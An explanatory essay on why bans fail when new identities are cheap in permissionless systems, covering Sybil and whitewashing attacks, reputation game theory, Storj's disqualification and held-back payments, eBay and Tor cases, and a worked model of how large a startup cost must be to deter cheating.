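# Startup costs for new identities in permissionless systems: when they deter repeated misconduct and when they fail

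## Why does a ban mean little when a new identity is free?

A startup cost for new identities is what an online system makes every newcomer spend or give up before treating them as well as an established participant. Designers use such costs where anyone can join under any name, because a ban has little force when the banned person can return under another name. The theory comes from game theory and the economics of reputation, and most of the practical cases come from file-sharing networks, online markets and cryptocurrencies.

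The Storj network pays people for spare disk space and sells that space to customers. An earlier version also paid operators for receiving data, and Storj Labs (2018), in the white paper for the next version, reports that some operators deleted files they were storing so that they could earn more by accepting new ones. Operators joined the earlier version by creating a pair of cryptographic keys, and a short code computed from one of the keys served as the machine's name on the network. If the network had blacklisted the name of every operator it caught, an operator could have generated new keys in a fraction of a second and offered the same disk, now empty, within about a minute under a name with no record.

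The current version of Storj does ban nodes, and *Why is my node disqualified?* says the ban is permanent after 40 failed audits in a row. Audits normally come at least once an hour, so an operator who has deleted all the stored data should last less than two days. But the ban applies only to the node's key. In the Storj forum thread *Your node has been disqualified, re-qualification?*, a banned operator asks how to return and learns that the old identity can't be used again, but that a couple of commands will create and register a new one. The ban can therefore deter misconduct only through the startup costs of a new identity.

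### What a key proves

A permissionless system is one that anyone can join without approval, usually by generating a key pair. An identity is a name or key that the system treats as one participant, no matter who controls it. A blacklist is a list of identities that the system or its members refuse to deal with.

Someone who uses a public key as a name signs messages with the matching private key, which they keep secret, and anyone can check the signatures against the public key. Nobody without the private key can impersonate the owner, so a good record stays with whoever earned it, unless they sell or lose the key. However, signatures can't prove that two keys belong to different people. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur noted that earlier work on electronic identity had concentrated on making names persistent and hard to forge, and had mostly overlooked whether they were distinct.

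When new keys are easy to create, a party can abuse them in two ways. In a Sybil attack, it operates many identities at the same time to gain influence or rewards. For example, a customer who wants ten copies of a file on ten independent machines may get ten copies on one disk and lose them all if it fails. In whitewashing, the party abandons an identity with a bad record and returns under a new one. A whitewasher needs only one identity at a time and gains by escaping punishment, whereas a Sybil attacker gains by being counted more than once. A defence against one can therefore be useless against the other.

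### Why a system cannot count its participants

Douceur asked whether a participant in a network with no trusted authority could be sure that the identities it deals with belong to separate parties. His assumptions favor the defender, since messages always arrive, cryptography works, and nobody can jam the network. The participant can either test newcomers itself or accept those whom others vouch for.

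A direct test must require something that one party could not do alone under two names. Douceur's main example is a computational puzzle, now known as proof of work. The tester sends a random number, and the newcomer must find values to attach to it so that a scrambling function (a hash) turns the whole into a string ending in *n* zeros. The newcomer can find these values only by trial and error, and each additional zero doubles the expected effort. The tester can check an answer in a single step.

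Computational puzzles have two weaknesses as a limit on identities. First, the puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest machine, so an attacker with ρ times that machine's resources can pass as ρ participants. If the network admits old laptops, somebody with a thousand laptops' worth of hardware gets a thousand identities. Second, unless the tester challenges every identity at the same moment, one machine can solve puzzles for one identity after another without limit, because its computing power is available again after each solution. Storage tests can do somewhat better, since the tester can keep asking to see the stored data, but then the test itself fills most of the disk space that the network wanted to use.

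Vouching doesn't keep out false identities either. If a participant accepts any newcomer for whom *q* accepted identities vouch, attackers who together hold *q* accepted identities can vouch for any number of false ones. Even a single weak machine can gain multiple identities if honest participants run their tests at different times, because it can present a different name to each group of *q* testers. With 10,000 honest participants and *q* = 10, it can gain 1,000 identities.

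Preventing all of this would require participants to have nearly equal resources, everybody to test all identities simultaneously, and the number of vouchers required to exceed the number of faulty participants in the whole system. Douceur judged that in a large network these conditions are "neither justifiable as assumptions nor practically realizable as system requirements." The proofs are only a few lines each, and it is hard to see a way around them without bringing back an authority. That authority may not be obvious. For example, Douceur pointed out that a network that names machines by their internet addresses relies on the bodies that hand out addresses.

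Some later proposals try to certify people without identifying them. Ford (2020), in *Identity and Personhood in Digital Democracy*, favours "pseudonym parties", public events at which each attendee receives one anonymous token, since a person can be in only one place at a time. That may suit voting, but attendance is a lot to require of someone who wants to rent out a spare disk, and the events still need organisers whom the attendees can watch. Most permissionless systems have no such certification, so nobody can verify "which real agent is hiding behind which identity," as Flashbots' research note on cryptocurrency markets, *Mechanism Design with Sybils*, puts it.

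Whitewashing is in one respect a harder problem than the Sybil attack. Even if a network met all of Douceur's conditions and could test every identity at once, a whitewasher would pass, having dropped the old identity before presenting the new one. A correct count of current participants does not show whether a newcomer cheated under an earlier identity.

Douceur's argument still leaves one tool, which is to demand resources for each identity. This imposes a startup cost on every identity but does not reveal how many people are behind them. Whether that cost can replace a lasting name depends on what the name was used for.

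### What a lasting name does

The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both complied. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, use these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Other complies | Other cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Complies** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
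| **Cheats** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

A player whose partner complies gets 2 by cheating and 1 by complying. If the partner cheats, the player gets 0 by cheating and −1 by complying. Two strangers who meet only once should therefore both cheat, and each gets 0.

When dealings repeat, cheating now can reduce a player's later payoffs. The weight of that loss depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the value today of one unit of payoff next period and lies between 0 and 1. It is below 1 because people are impatient and because the dealings may end. Friedman and Resnick model only the second reason. In their model, a fraction α of the players leaves after each period, so 1 − α serves as the discount factor.

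Take a player whose partners all comply, and suppose that any cheating comes to light at once and leads to a permanent ban. By complying for ever the player earns

1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ).

This sum is the honest value, V, of an established identity. A player who cheats earns 2 now and nothing afterwards. Complying is at least as good when V = 1/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, that is, when δ is at least ½. At δ = 0.9, V is 10, compared with 2 from cheating.

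The punishment need not be so harsh. Under the rule that Friedman and Resnick study, players cheat only against somebody who broke the rule in the previous period, and the offender must comply while being cheated for that one period. The offender gains 1 by cheating but loses 2 in the next period, getting −1 instead of 1. Cheating brings no net gain when 2δ ≥ 1, which gives the same threshold of ½.

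Friedman and Resnick match players at random in every period and let each player see the full history of the other's name. Players can therefore punish someone for mistreating a third party, which can sustain cooperation in a large market even when the same two people don't meet repeatedly. But the history is tied to the name, so a player who returns under a new one has no record for others to find.

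If names are free and everyone still trusts newcomers, a player can cheat, collect 2, discard the name and do the same next period. That earns 2/(1 − δ), twice the honest value for any δ. At δ = 0.9, cheating earns 20 and honesty earns 10. Patience made honesty the better choice when names were fixed, but it no longer does, because a player can take a new name and keep the future earnings that the ban was supposed to take away.

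The 20 lasts only as long as there are trusting people left to cheat. In *Robust Incentive Techniques for Peer-to-Peer Networks*, Feldman, Lai and colleagues (2004) simulated a file-sharing network in which each download raised the recipient's payoff by 7 and lowered the provider's by 1. Some players never served anyone and changed names after every transaction. Others served people in proportion to what those people had given, and gave strangers the benefit of the doubt. Cooperation collapsed because the generous players could not tell these whitewashers from honest newcomers. Players tended to switch to whatever strategy was scoring well, so the whitewashers' success drew in others.

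Players can sustain cooperation even with free names if everybody cheats from then on once anybody cheats. This rule needs no names because it punishes the whole population. Friedman and Resnick show that it works in theory for δ of at least ½, but fails if players make even occasional mistakes, since a single mistake ends cooperation for good and somebody in a large population will make one almost at once.

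### The price of the next identity

The remaining option is to make an identity with no record (a newcomer) worth less than one with a record of good conduct (a veteran). The startup cost, K, is what a newcomer must spend or forgo before the system treats it as well as a veteran.

Part of K is resources spent: a fee, or electricity and computing time. The rest is income forgone while the newcomer earns less than a veteran would. If a system asks for an outlay *c* and then for L periods of work without pay, where a veteran would earn 1 per period, the cost at the moment of joining is

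K = c + (1 + δ + … + δ^(L−1)).

With δ = 0.9 and three unpaid periods, the income forgone comes to 2.71.

Storj uses both parts. Finding a valid identity takes a couple of hours of processor time on average, according to Storj's *We need great storage node operators for the V3 network*. That is very little, and more of the burden comes afterwards. A new machine is vetted for at least one payment cycle, during which it is paid but receives less data to store. The network also withholds 75% of a newcomer's revenue for three months, then 50% for three and 25% for three more, under the schedule in Storj's *How does held back amount work?*. On steady revenue that adds up to four and a half months' income. An operator who stays gets half of it back after the fifteenth month and the rest on leaving in good order, so for honest operators much of this is delay. One operator in the forum thread *Node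 disqualified...WHY?* thought even the withheld money mattered less than people suppose, because "it is the loss of long term income that hurts." This is only one operator's opinion, but it fits the arithmetic, because a machine that starts again has an empty disk.

It is tempting to think that a veteran behaves well because joining was expensive. The expense of joining is gone whichever way the veteran now acts. With the payoffs used above and δ = 0.9, a veteran who complies can look forward to 10. One who cheats once, returns next period under a new name and then behaves gets

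2 + 0.9 × (10 − K).

K in this expression is the cost of the next identity. What the veteran paid for the current one isn't part of the comparison, and matters only because the veteran would have to pay it again after a ban. Money that the system still holds and could confiscate does count, because the veteran can still lose it. How large K has to be also depends on how often cheats are caught and how often honest participants are banned by mistake, but when K is zero, the veteran gets 11 by cheating and 10 by complying.

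A founder who joined before there was any charge has as much reason to behave as a newcomer who paid in full, provided both would face the same charge on returning. If the system abolishes the charge, it no longer deters either of them, whatever the newcomer paid. The same reasoning applies when the charge changes. Storj Labs lets the servers that assign data to machines set their own minimum puzzle difficulty, and expects them to raise it over time while leaving existing data in place as far as possible. An operator who joined when the puzzle was easier can keep the files already on the disk, but would have to solve the harder puzzle to return after a ban.

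## What do people do when identities are cheap?

Under Friedman and Resnick's payoffs, a player who can freely take new names earns twice as much by cheating as by being honest, as long as others trust strangers. *Identity Changes and the Efficiency of Reputation Systems* (Wibral, 2014) tested in a laboratory whether people behave that way. Students played a trust game as buyers and sellers, each starting every round with 10 units. The buyer sent the seller any part of the 10, the experimenter tripled the amount sent, and the seller chose how much to return. The buyer then rated the seller good, neutral or bad, and the next buyer saw the seller's record.

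In one version of the game, ratings were permanent. In another, a seller could erase their record for free at the start of any round, and the next buyer saw only the label "new player". Genuine newcomers also arrived in rounds 4, 8 and 13 of the 20, so buyers couldn't tell whether a "new player" was a newcomer or a seller who had erased their record. A third version had no ratings. Each version ran for eight sessions of twelve students, 288 people in all.

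| Average per round | No ratings | Erasable ratings | Permanent ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount the buyer sent | 5.16 | 6.00 | 7.04 |
| Buyer's return on it | 16% | 36% | 61% |
| Buyer's earnings | 11.07 | 12.33 | 14.49 |
| Seller's earnings | 19.25 | 19.67 | 19.58 |

Sellers as a group earned about the same whether ratings were erasable or permanent, so buyers bore the whole loss from erasable ratings. Buyers also sent nothing in 15% of rounds when ratings were erasable, compared with 8% when they were permanent.

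Sellers erased their records in 28% of the rounds in which they could, mostly when doing so was profitable. Buyers sent an average of 3.29 to a seller with one more bad rating than good, and 4.88 to a "new player". Of the sellers with that slightly bad record, 86% erased it. As a result, nine in ten "new players" after the first round were existing sellers who had erased their records, and buyers lost 10% of what they sent to them. Genuine newcomers gave buyers a return of 40%, but buyers could not identify them.

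Buyers sent newcomers less than the 6.79 they sent a seller with one more good rating than bad, but the difference was too small. Given which sellers appeared as "new players", buyers would have done best to send them nothing. Because buyers sent more than that, sellers with mostly bad ratings earned 20.74 a round, while those with mostly good ratings earned 18.39. When ratings were permanent, the two groups earned about the same.

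The effects on trust and returns are only moderately certain. Wibral's comparison of session averages gave *p*-values of 0.09 and 0.06, though a simpler buying-and-shipping game with 96 more students showed the same pattern. When identities are easy to replace, some people seem to cheat and switch to a new one, but many keep theirs and behave well. About half of the sellers ended with mostly good ratings even when they could erase bad ones. In the last round, with no reputation left to protect, 11 of the 34 sellers who received anything still gave the buyer a profit of at least 50%.

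### eBay sellers after a bad rating

Name changes are much harder to observe outside the laboratory. Cabral and Hortaçsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, studied them indirectly by reconstructing the feedback histories of eBay sellers. An earlier draft, Cabral and Hortaçsu (2006), describes a sample of 819 sellers of gold coins, coin sets, laptops and Beanie Babies, whose pages they collected monthly between October 2002 and March 2003. The median seller had 397 positive comments and one negative. They used the number of comments per week as a proxy for sales, and counted neutral comments as negative because eBay users seemed to read them that way.

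A typical seller's sales grew by 5% a week before the first negative comment and shrank by 8% a week afterwards. (The draft had 7% for both figures.) Later negative comments arrived 25% faster than the first and did much less damage. Buyers evidently react to negative comments, but the faster arrival of later ones suggests that sellers react too. In Cabral and Hortaçsu's model, a seller with a perfect record works hard to keep it. Once the record is lost, extra effort earns less, so some sellers stop making it.

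Sellers with worse records were also more likely to leave, and just before leaving they received more negative comments than their career average. This would happen if sellers used up a name's good reputation before dropping it, but also if their businesses were failing. In the first version of their work, Cabral and Hortaçsu (2004) suggested that some of those who left might return under a new identity, but the data can't show how many did because a feedback history ends when the seller drops the name.

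### Attacks on open networks

The same difficulty applies to whitewashing in file-sharing networks, where the evidence is mainly the simulation by Feldman and colleagues. A user with a new identity can immediately download from anyone who trusts strangers, so the harm starts with the first download. A startup period in which newcomers earn nothing therefore doesn't protect the network, since whitewashers never meant to earn anything. To protect itself, the network would have to make newcomers contribute before they can download.

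An eclipse attack needs more than one identity at a time. A computer in the Bitcoin or Ethereum network learns about transactions only from the peers it is connected to, so an attacker who holds all its connections controls what its owner sees. *Eclipse Attacks on Bitcoin's Peer-to-Peer Network* (Heilman, Kendler and colleagues, 2015) introduced the attack on Bitcoin, where it took hundreds of machines with separate internet addresses. *Low-Resource Eclipse Attacks on Ethereum's Peer-to-Peer Network* (Marcus, Heilman and Goldberg, 2018) showed that on Ethereum it took two machines with one address each. Ethereum's software recognised peers by their public keys alone, and one machine could generate thousands of keys in seconds.

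By default, the most popular Ethereum program kept up to 25 connections, and other machines could open all 25. The attacker waited for the victim to restart, or crashed it with a malformed message, and then filled every slot with connections from its own identities. Making the program open some connections itself would not have been enough, because it chose peers for these from a table that was empty after every restart, and a public formula determined each identity's place in that table. An attacker could therefore work out which identities the victim would be likely to choose, generate them, and keep contacting the victim so that they entered the table.

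Once the victim is isolated, the attacker can profit in several ways. In one example from Marcus and colleagues, Alice wants to bid in an automated auction only if fewer than five bids have been made. The attacker shows her an out-of-date count, waits for her to sign a bid, and passes it to the real network, where the count is higher.

The identities used in an eclipse attack have almost nothing to do beforehand. At most they answer routine messages, as honest peers do. If the network made them wait a month, the attacker could start a month earlier and do the harm after the wait. A single payment at entry does not limit the attack for long either. *Beyond Identity Creation* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) points out that an identity that costs K to create and stays in use for T periods costs only K/T per period, so any entry price becomes small if the attacker keeps the identity long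 enough. Marcus and colleagues recommended recognising peers by internet address and key together, because addresses are harder to get in bulk, and Ethereum's developers adopted several of their other proposals in February 2018. Machines are still vulnerable when they restart, as *Eclipse Attacks on Ethereum's Peer-to-Peer Network* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) shows with a working attack that isolates a restarting machine on the current version of Ethereum.

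Tor, a network for anonymous browsing, has had to deal with a large attacker. It sends a user's traffic through three relays run by volunteers, so that no single relay reveals both who the user is and what they are visiting. *Identifying and characterizing Sybils in the Tor network* (2016) explains that someone who runs both the first and the last relay can identify the user by matching the timing of the traffic at the two ends. Tor deliberately keeps the barrier to entry low. In *Malicious relays and the health of the Tor network*, gk (2022) of the Tor Project writes that this openness brings in people with different backgrounds and makes the network more robust, but also makes it easier for malicious operators to attack users.

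A researcher known as Nusenu traced a large group of relays to one unknown operator, named KAX17. Security Affairs' *KAX17 threat actor is attempting to deanonymize Tor users* reproduces figures showing that a user had a 16% chance of entering Tor through one of these relays and, at the peak, a 35% chance of getting one in the middle position. According to The Record's *A mysterious threat actor is running hundreds of malicious Tor relays* (2021), Tor's security team removed all of the group's exit relays in October 2020, and a new batch of exit relays without contact details appeared immediately afterwards. Nusenu thought the new relays very likely belonged to KAX17 but couldn't link them to it. If Nusenu was right, the operator was both a Sybil attacker and a whitewasher. The Tor Project removed hundreds more KAX17 relays in 2021.

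A relay must carry traffic before it is useful to a spy, and the more it carries, the more users Tor sends to it. This work costs money, but a spy who only watches traffic can run a relay properly for years. The startup cost is then just part of the attacker's budget, and the harm continues long after any startup period ends. Nobody knows what KAX17 wanted. A more visible operator altered Bitcoin addresses in the traffic leaving its relays to divert payments. Paganini, writing for Security Affairs, reported that this operator still controlled over 10% of Tor's exit capacity on August 8, 2020. Such theft leaves evidence for victims to report, so the relay is more likely to be banned while it is still useful to its operator.

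If any account can vote or leave ratings, a false account can do harm as soon as it exists. eBay made this harder in 1999, before Cabral and Hortaçsu's study, by requiring each rating to belong to a particular sale. A seller who wants false praise must list an item, buy it through a second account and pay eBay's fee, which is due even if nothing is shipped. A false rating therefore costs roughly the fee on the cheapest item eBay will list. False criticism may have more effect than false praise. In Wibral's experiment with permanent ratings, each additional good rating raised the amount buyers sent by 0.17 and each bad one lowered it by 0.52, so one malicious rating could undo about three good ones.

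Steemit, a social network that pays for popular posts in cryptocurrency, gives more weight to the votes of people who hold more of its currency. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) cites an analysis of four years of Steemit data that found a significant number of bot accounts voting posts down. A false voter must hold currency to have much influence, but it can have that influence from the first day. Voting doesn't spend the currency, so the voter can use the same holding again after misconduct unless something takes it away.

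Networks that pay for physical infrastructure face a different problem, because providers can fake the work itself. Helium pays people to provide wireless coverage, and Filecoin pays them to store data. Helium checks coverage by having nearby hotspots confirm one another's signals. Someone who owns several hotspots can register them at scattered locations, keep them all in one room, and have them confirm each other. Providers can also buy their own service through a second identity. Suppose a provider spends 100 units this way and gets back 95 after a network fee of 5. If the network also pays a reward of 20 units in newly issued currency for the service, the provider gains 15 without serving anyone.

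Qazi (2026), in *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols*, calls self-dealing prevalent in such networks and says that Helium and Filecoin have both suffered substantial attacks of these two kinds, but gives no figure for the losses. A false hotspot has to pass checks before it earns anything, and if newcomers work without pay, the network loses no rewards until that period is over. But a cheat loses less from an unpaid period than an honest provider does. For L periods, the honest provider supplies real service for nothing, while the cheat only appears to provide service and forgoes rewards it had no right to.

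### The disposable accomplice

The false buyer in the last example is also a disposable accomplice, a throwaway identity that cheats for the benefit of a clean one. If the network notices suspicious purchases and bans the account that made them, the provider loses only an account that had no other purpose. The identity that collects the rewards keeps its record, deposit and future income. This tactic works wherever one identity can help another, as when a false customer praises a seller or a false critic attacks the seller's rival.

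An accomplice weakens a startup cost in a way that plain whitewashing does not, because it has to incur only as much of the cost K as its job requires. A veteran who cheats under their own identity and returns under a new one has to incur all of K or remain a second-class participant.

In the earlier case with δ = 0.9, no entry fee and three unpaid periods, K is 2.71. If the cheating gain, g, is 2 and the system always catches the cheat, a veteran who cheats in person gains 2 now but loses 2.71 next period, worth 2.44 today, so honesty is better. But suppose a newcomer can submit ratings after one unpaid period, and a false rating would bring the veteran the same gain. The accomplice then costs 1 today and brings in 2 next period, worth 1.80 today, for a profit of 0.80. The veteran can repeat this for as long as new identities are available. Adding unpaid periods wouldn't help unless newcomers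 also had to wait longer before they could rate anybody.

If a system tries to deter false praise by punishing whoever benefits, anyone can get a competitor punished by buying false praise for it. To prevent this, the system would need evidence that the identities giving and receiving the praise have the same owner, which a permissionless system generally doesn't have.

### Why copying a good reputation works

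Changing how reputations are computed, for example by giving more weight to ratings from people who are themselves well rated, cannot always make false raters harmless. Cheng and Friedman proved that no symmetric reputation function is sybilproof, although, as Prost notes, some asymmetric ones are. A reputation function gives each participant a score based on the network of who has endorsed whom. It is symmetric if the scores depend only on the pattern of endorsements, so that swapping participants' names only swaps their scores. It is sybilproof if nobody can do better by adding false identities.

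A network of four people shows the problem. Bob and Carol have endorsed Ann, and nobody has endorsed Dan:

Bob → Ann ← Carol  Dan

Any sensible function puts Ann above Dan. Dan now creates two identities, D1 and D2, and has both endorse him:

Bob → Ann ← Carol  D1 → Dan ← D2

The two halves of the network have the same structure, and a symmetric function scores participants by structure alone, so it must give Dan the same score as Ann. Weighting endorsements by the endorser's own score makes no difference, because D1 and D2 have the same scores as Bob and Carol. In a larger network, Dan would need more identities but could still copy the structure around the best-rated participant.

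An asymmetric function avoids this problem by treating some participants as special. If all trust has to flow from Ann along chains of endorsements that she starts, Dan's half gets none, no matter how many identities he adds, because no endorsement leads into it from hers. Prost describes one early example, Advogato, which limits the number of malicious identities it can accept by computing trust as a flow from a chosen starting point. But choosing a starting point isn't always enough. EigenTrust, a well-known method for file-sharing networks, relies on peers trusted in advance and is still not sybilproof. Somebody also has to choose whom to trust first, which brings back a little of the authority that a permissionless system was supposed to do without.

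The theorem assumes that identities are free. If each one had a price, Dan could still copy Ann's position, but he would pay twice that price, and far more to copy someone with a thousand endorsements.

### When false identities spread

How high the startup cost must be can depend on what other participants do. *Manipulating Scrip Systems* (Kash, Friedman and Halpern, 2009) studies networks with an internal currency, called scrip, which users earn by serving others and spend on being served. In its model, one participant at a time asks for a service that costs one unit of scrip, and the system picks a provider at random from the able participants who volunteer. Somebody who volunteers under two names is roughly twice as likely to be picked. The false identity needs only to volunteer and does no damage that anyone could call misconduct, but its owner gets work that others would have had.

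A participant who runs out of scrip can't buy anything. Let *r* be the chance of earning a unit in a given round, when volunteering, divided by the chance of wanting to spend one, and let the participant stop volunteering on reaching *k* units. Kash and colleagues show that the share of requests the participant can pay for is

(r − r^(k+1)) / (1 − r^(k+1)),

or k/(k + 1) when r = 1. With *k* = 5, this gives:

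| r | Share of requests paid for |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% |
| 1 | 83% |
| 1.5 | 95% |
| 2 | 98% |

A participant who starts at r = 0.5 gains 34 percentage points from the first false identity, 12 from the second and 3 from the third. Because the benefit shrinks so quickly, Kash and colleagues expect a modest cost per identity to stop most people from creating many.

A few participants with many false identities can even make the network as a whole better off. They nearly always have scrip to spend, which creates work for others, and they quickly reach their limit and stop competing for jobs. Relying on this would be unwise because the same process can also crash the system by leaving everybody with so much scrip that nobody is willing to work. Kash and colleagues note that a designer can get the benefit more safely by adjusting the amount of scrip.

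When many people create false identities, those who haven't are picked less often, and their *r* falls. In an honest network, someone at *r* = 1 can pay for 83% of requests, and a false identity would add only 15 percentage points. If other people's false identities push that person down to *r* = 0.5, creating one would add 34 points. A cost per identity equivalent to 20 points would therefore deter this person at first, but not after enough others have cheated.

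## How large must the startup cost be?

Someone tempted to cheat weighs a gain now against the risk of having to replace a banned identity later. The simple model below shows how large the startup cost K must be for the risk to outweigh the gain. The model is an illustration with invented figures, not a published result.

### The condition for one participant

A veteran who complies earns *v* per period, net of the cost of the work and whatever they could have earned elsewhere. Their honest value is therefore V = v/(1 − δ). Cheating once adds *g* to that period's earnings, but with probability *p* the system catches the cheat and bans the identity at the end of the period. The cheat can then incur K to become a veteran again, which leaves V − K, or quit and get nothing. A ban therefore costs them min(K, V), the smaller of K and V.

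The loss comes a period later than the gain, and only if the system catches the cheat. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if

g ≤ δ · p · min(K, V).

Checking a single act of cheating is enough. If cheating once loses money on average, cheating repeatedly does too, because a veteran who gets away with it, or who replaces a banned identity, is in the same position as before.

Raising K above V adds no deterrence, because a banned participant would rather quit than pay more for an identity than it is worth. If an identity is worth 80, a replacement cost of 1,000 deters no more than a replacement cost of 80. It also keeps honest people out, since a newcomer who means to comply gains V − K by joining. K must therefore lie in the range

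g/(δp) ≤ K ≤ V.

If the lower limit is above the upper one, no startup cost works. The designer then has to catch more cheats, reduce what they can gain, or make honest participation more valuable.

Dues that newcomers pay to veterans count towards K, while a stockpile of spare identities reduces it. If the system can confiscate a deposit, a user who misbehaves could lose that in addition to K.

### A worked example

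Suppose a storage network pays operators 10 per period for work that costs them 6, so *v* is 4. With δ = 0.95, V is 80. An operator can gain 20 by cheating once, and the network catches half of those who do. K must then be at least 20/(0.95 × 0.5) = 42.1 and at most 80.

The network imposes this cost by making newcomers work for L periods without pay. Newcomers and veterans do the same work, so the difference between them is the missing pay, and

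K = 10(1 − δ^L)/(1 − δ).

| Unpaid periods (L) | Startup cost (K) | Largest gain deterred | Value of joining honestly (V − K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28.5 | 13.5 | 51.5 |
| 4 | 37.1 | 17.6 | 42.9 |
| 5 | 45.2 | 21.5 | 34.8 |
| 7 | 60.3 | 28.7 | 19.7 |
| 9 | 74.0 | 35.1 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 80.3 | 38.0 | −0.3 |

Between five and nine unpaid periods would deter cheating without deterring honest newcomers. With four, cheating once brings an average profit of 2.4, and with ten, an honest newcomer would expect to lose money by joining.

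If the network catches only a quarter of cheats, K has to be at least 84.2. The identity is worth only 80, which is the most a ban can take away, so no startup period is long enough. A one-in-four chance of losing 80 next period is equivalent to losing 19 today, which is less than the gain of 20. The network would have to catch at least 26% of cheats for any startup cost to work.

Designers rarely know *p*, because undetected cheating leaves no record, and this is a reason to avoid the bottom of the range. Five unpaid periods are enough only if the network catches at least 47% of cheats, while seven are enough if it catches at least 35%. The two extra periods cost each honest newcomer about 15.

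### Fines and firing

The condition closely resembles one in the economics of crime. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to benefit more from it than from other uses of their time. For someone who cares only about average gains and losses, a fine *f* deters an offence when g ≤ p · f. A ban works like a fine of δ · min(K, V).

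Doubling the fine therefore makes up for catching half as many offenders. Because catching people is expensive and raising a fine costs almost nothing, Becker concluded that society does best with very high fines and very little detection if offenders are indifferent to risk. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, note that an offender's wealth limits how large a fine can be. The corresponding limit for a ban is V.

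But only people who are convicted pay a fine, whereas every newcomer bears the startup cost. In the example, going from five unpaid periods to nine would lower the share of cheats the network needs to catch from 47% to 28%, and would also reduce the value of joining honestly from 34.8 to 6.0. Becker's case for severe punishment and little detection is therefore much weaker here, because the network would save on audits by making honest newcomers worse off.

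There is also some evidence that severity deters less than the formula implies. Becker reports a common view among people with judicial experience that the likelihood of punishment matters more than its size, and early estimates from American state figures on seven serious crimes mostly supported it. Becker's explanation was that offenders like risk. Polinsky and Shavell add that offenders may be especially impatient, so that the later years of a prison sentence mean little to them. The later months of an unpaid startup period might mean just as little to a cheat. These findings concern crimes such as burglary and robbery, though, and may not apply to people who run storage machines.

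Labor economics has a similar condition. In Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, workers can either make an effort that costs them *e* or shirk, and employers catch and fire shirkers at a rate *q*. Workers make the effort if

q(V_E − V_U) ≥ e,

where V_E is the value of having a job and V_U is the value of being unemployed. The difference between the two does the work of K. If a fired worker could walk straight into another job, the difference would be zero and everyone would shirk, just as players cheat when new names are free and strangers are trusting.

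Shapiro and Stiglitz assume that all workers are identical, so being fired carries no stigma and the next employer learns nothing from it. They call this their strongest assumption. The assumption is questionable for real workers, who have employment histories, but it accurately describes someone who returns with a fresh cryptographic key.

In their model, unemployment makes losing a job costly. Each firm tries to pay more than the going wage so that its workers have something to lose. When all firms do this, they hire fewer people, and anyone who is fired has to wait for another job. A startup period is a similar wait, except that the designer chooses its length and the newcomer may have to work during it.

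Higher pay also helps in a permissionless system. In the example where the network catches only a quarter of cheats, raising pay from 10 to 12 would raise V from 80 to 120. A startup lasting 9 to 13 periods would then work, whereas no length worked at the lower pay.

Better alternatives have the opposite effect. Shapiro and Stiglitz find that higher unemployment benefits force firms to pay higher wages, because workers lose less when they are fired. For a storage operator, the equivalent is a rival network that would rent the same disk. If the operator could earn 3 per period there, net of costs, *v* would fall from 4 to 1 and V from 80 to 20. The required K would still be 42.1, which is more than V, so no startup cost would work. A ban from one network may therefore do little to deter operators who can easily move to another.

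### Mistaken bans

Audits can also fail honest participants, for example after a power cut or a disk failure. Let η be the chance per period that the system bans an honest identity by mistake, and let *p* be the total chance that it bans a cheating one. Mistaken bans narrow the range for K by raising its lower limit and reducing its upper limit.

The lower limit rises because honest participants can also be banned. Cheating increases the chance of a ban only from η to *p*, so the startup cost K must be at least g/(δ(p − η)). Polinsky and Shavell similarly argue that when courts convict innocent people, they weaken deterrence by narrowing the gap between what offenders and law-abiding people can expect.

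The upper limit falls because honest participants must sometimes pay K again. An honest veteran now loses an average of δηK per period, so their value is (v − δηK)/(1 − δ). Joining is worthwhile only if this is at least K. The full range is therefore

g/(δ(p − η)) ≤ K ≤ v/(1 − δ(1 − η)).

In the example with *p* = 0.5, this gives:

| Mistaken bans per period (η) | Lowest K that deters | Highest K that honest newcomers accept |
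|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.1 | 80.0 |
| 2% | 43.9 | 58.0 |
| 5% | 46.8 | 41.0 |

At 2%, only a startup phase of six or seven unpaid periods works. Five periods now fall just short, partly because each one costs a newcomer a little less than before. The newcomer gives up a veteran's pay, but a mistaken ban might have taken away some of that pay anyway.

No startup cost works once η, the rate of mistaken bans, reaches about 4%, or one every 25 periods. Raising η from 0 to 5% increases the lower limit on the startup cost by only 4.7 but cuts the upper limit almost in half. A designer who considered only deterrence could easily miss this, because mistaken bans mainly drive honest people away.

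Qazi derives a more general version of the lower limit for networks that pay for physical infrastructure. The gain from each kind of cheating is divided by the resulting increase in the chance of failing an audit, and the penalty must be at least as large as the largest of these ratios. The largest ratio may not come from the most profitable kind of cheating. Suppose η is 2% and a subtler way to cheat gains only 5 but raises the chance of a ban from 2% to 12%. Deterring it takes a K of 52.6, more than the 43.9 needed to deter the cruder method, which gains 20. Qazi also shows that no penalty based only on passing or failing can deter a kind of cheating that doesn't make failure more likely.

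Requiring more evidence before a ban can reduce mistakes. Storj's rule of 40 failed audits in a row is very unlikely to ban a machine that occasionally fails an audit by accident. But used alone, such a rule would also miss careful cheats. An operator who deleted half of the files would pass about half of the audits and almost never fail 40 in a row. The stricter standard lowers both η and *p*, and whether it helps depends on which falls more.

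A platform can also demote offenders instead of banning them, but they may then whitewash by rejoining under a new identity. *Social Norms for Online Communities* (2011) gives the condition for preventing this: the gain from replacing a damaged reputation with a fresh one must not exceed the cost of rejoining. The rating scheme in *Socially-Optimal Design of Service Exchange Platforms with Imperfect Monitoring* (2013) needs only a small cost of rejoining because it keeps high-rated users only slightly better off than low-rated ones.

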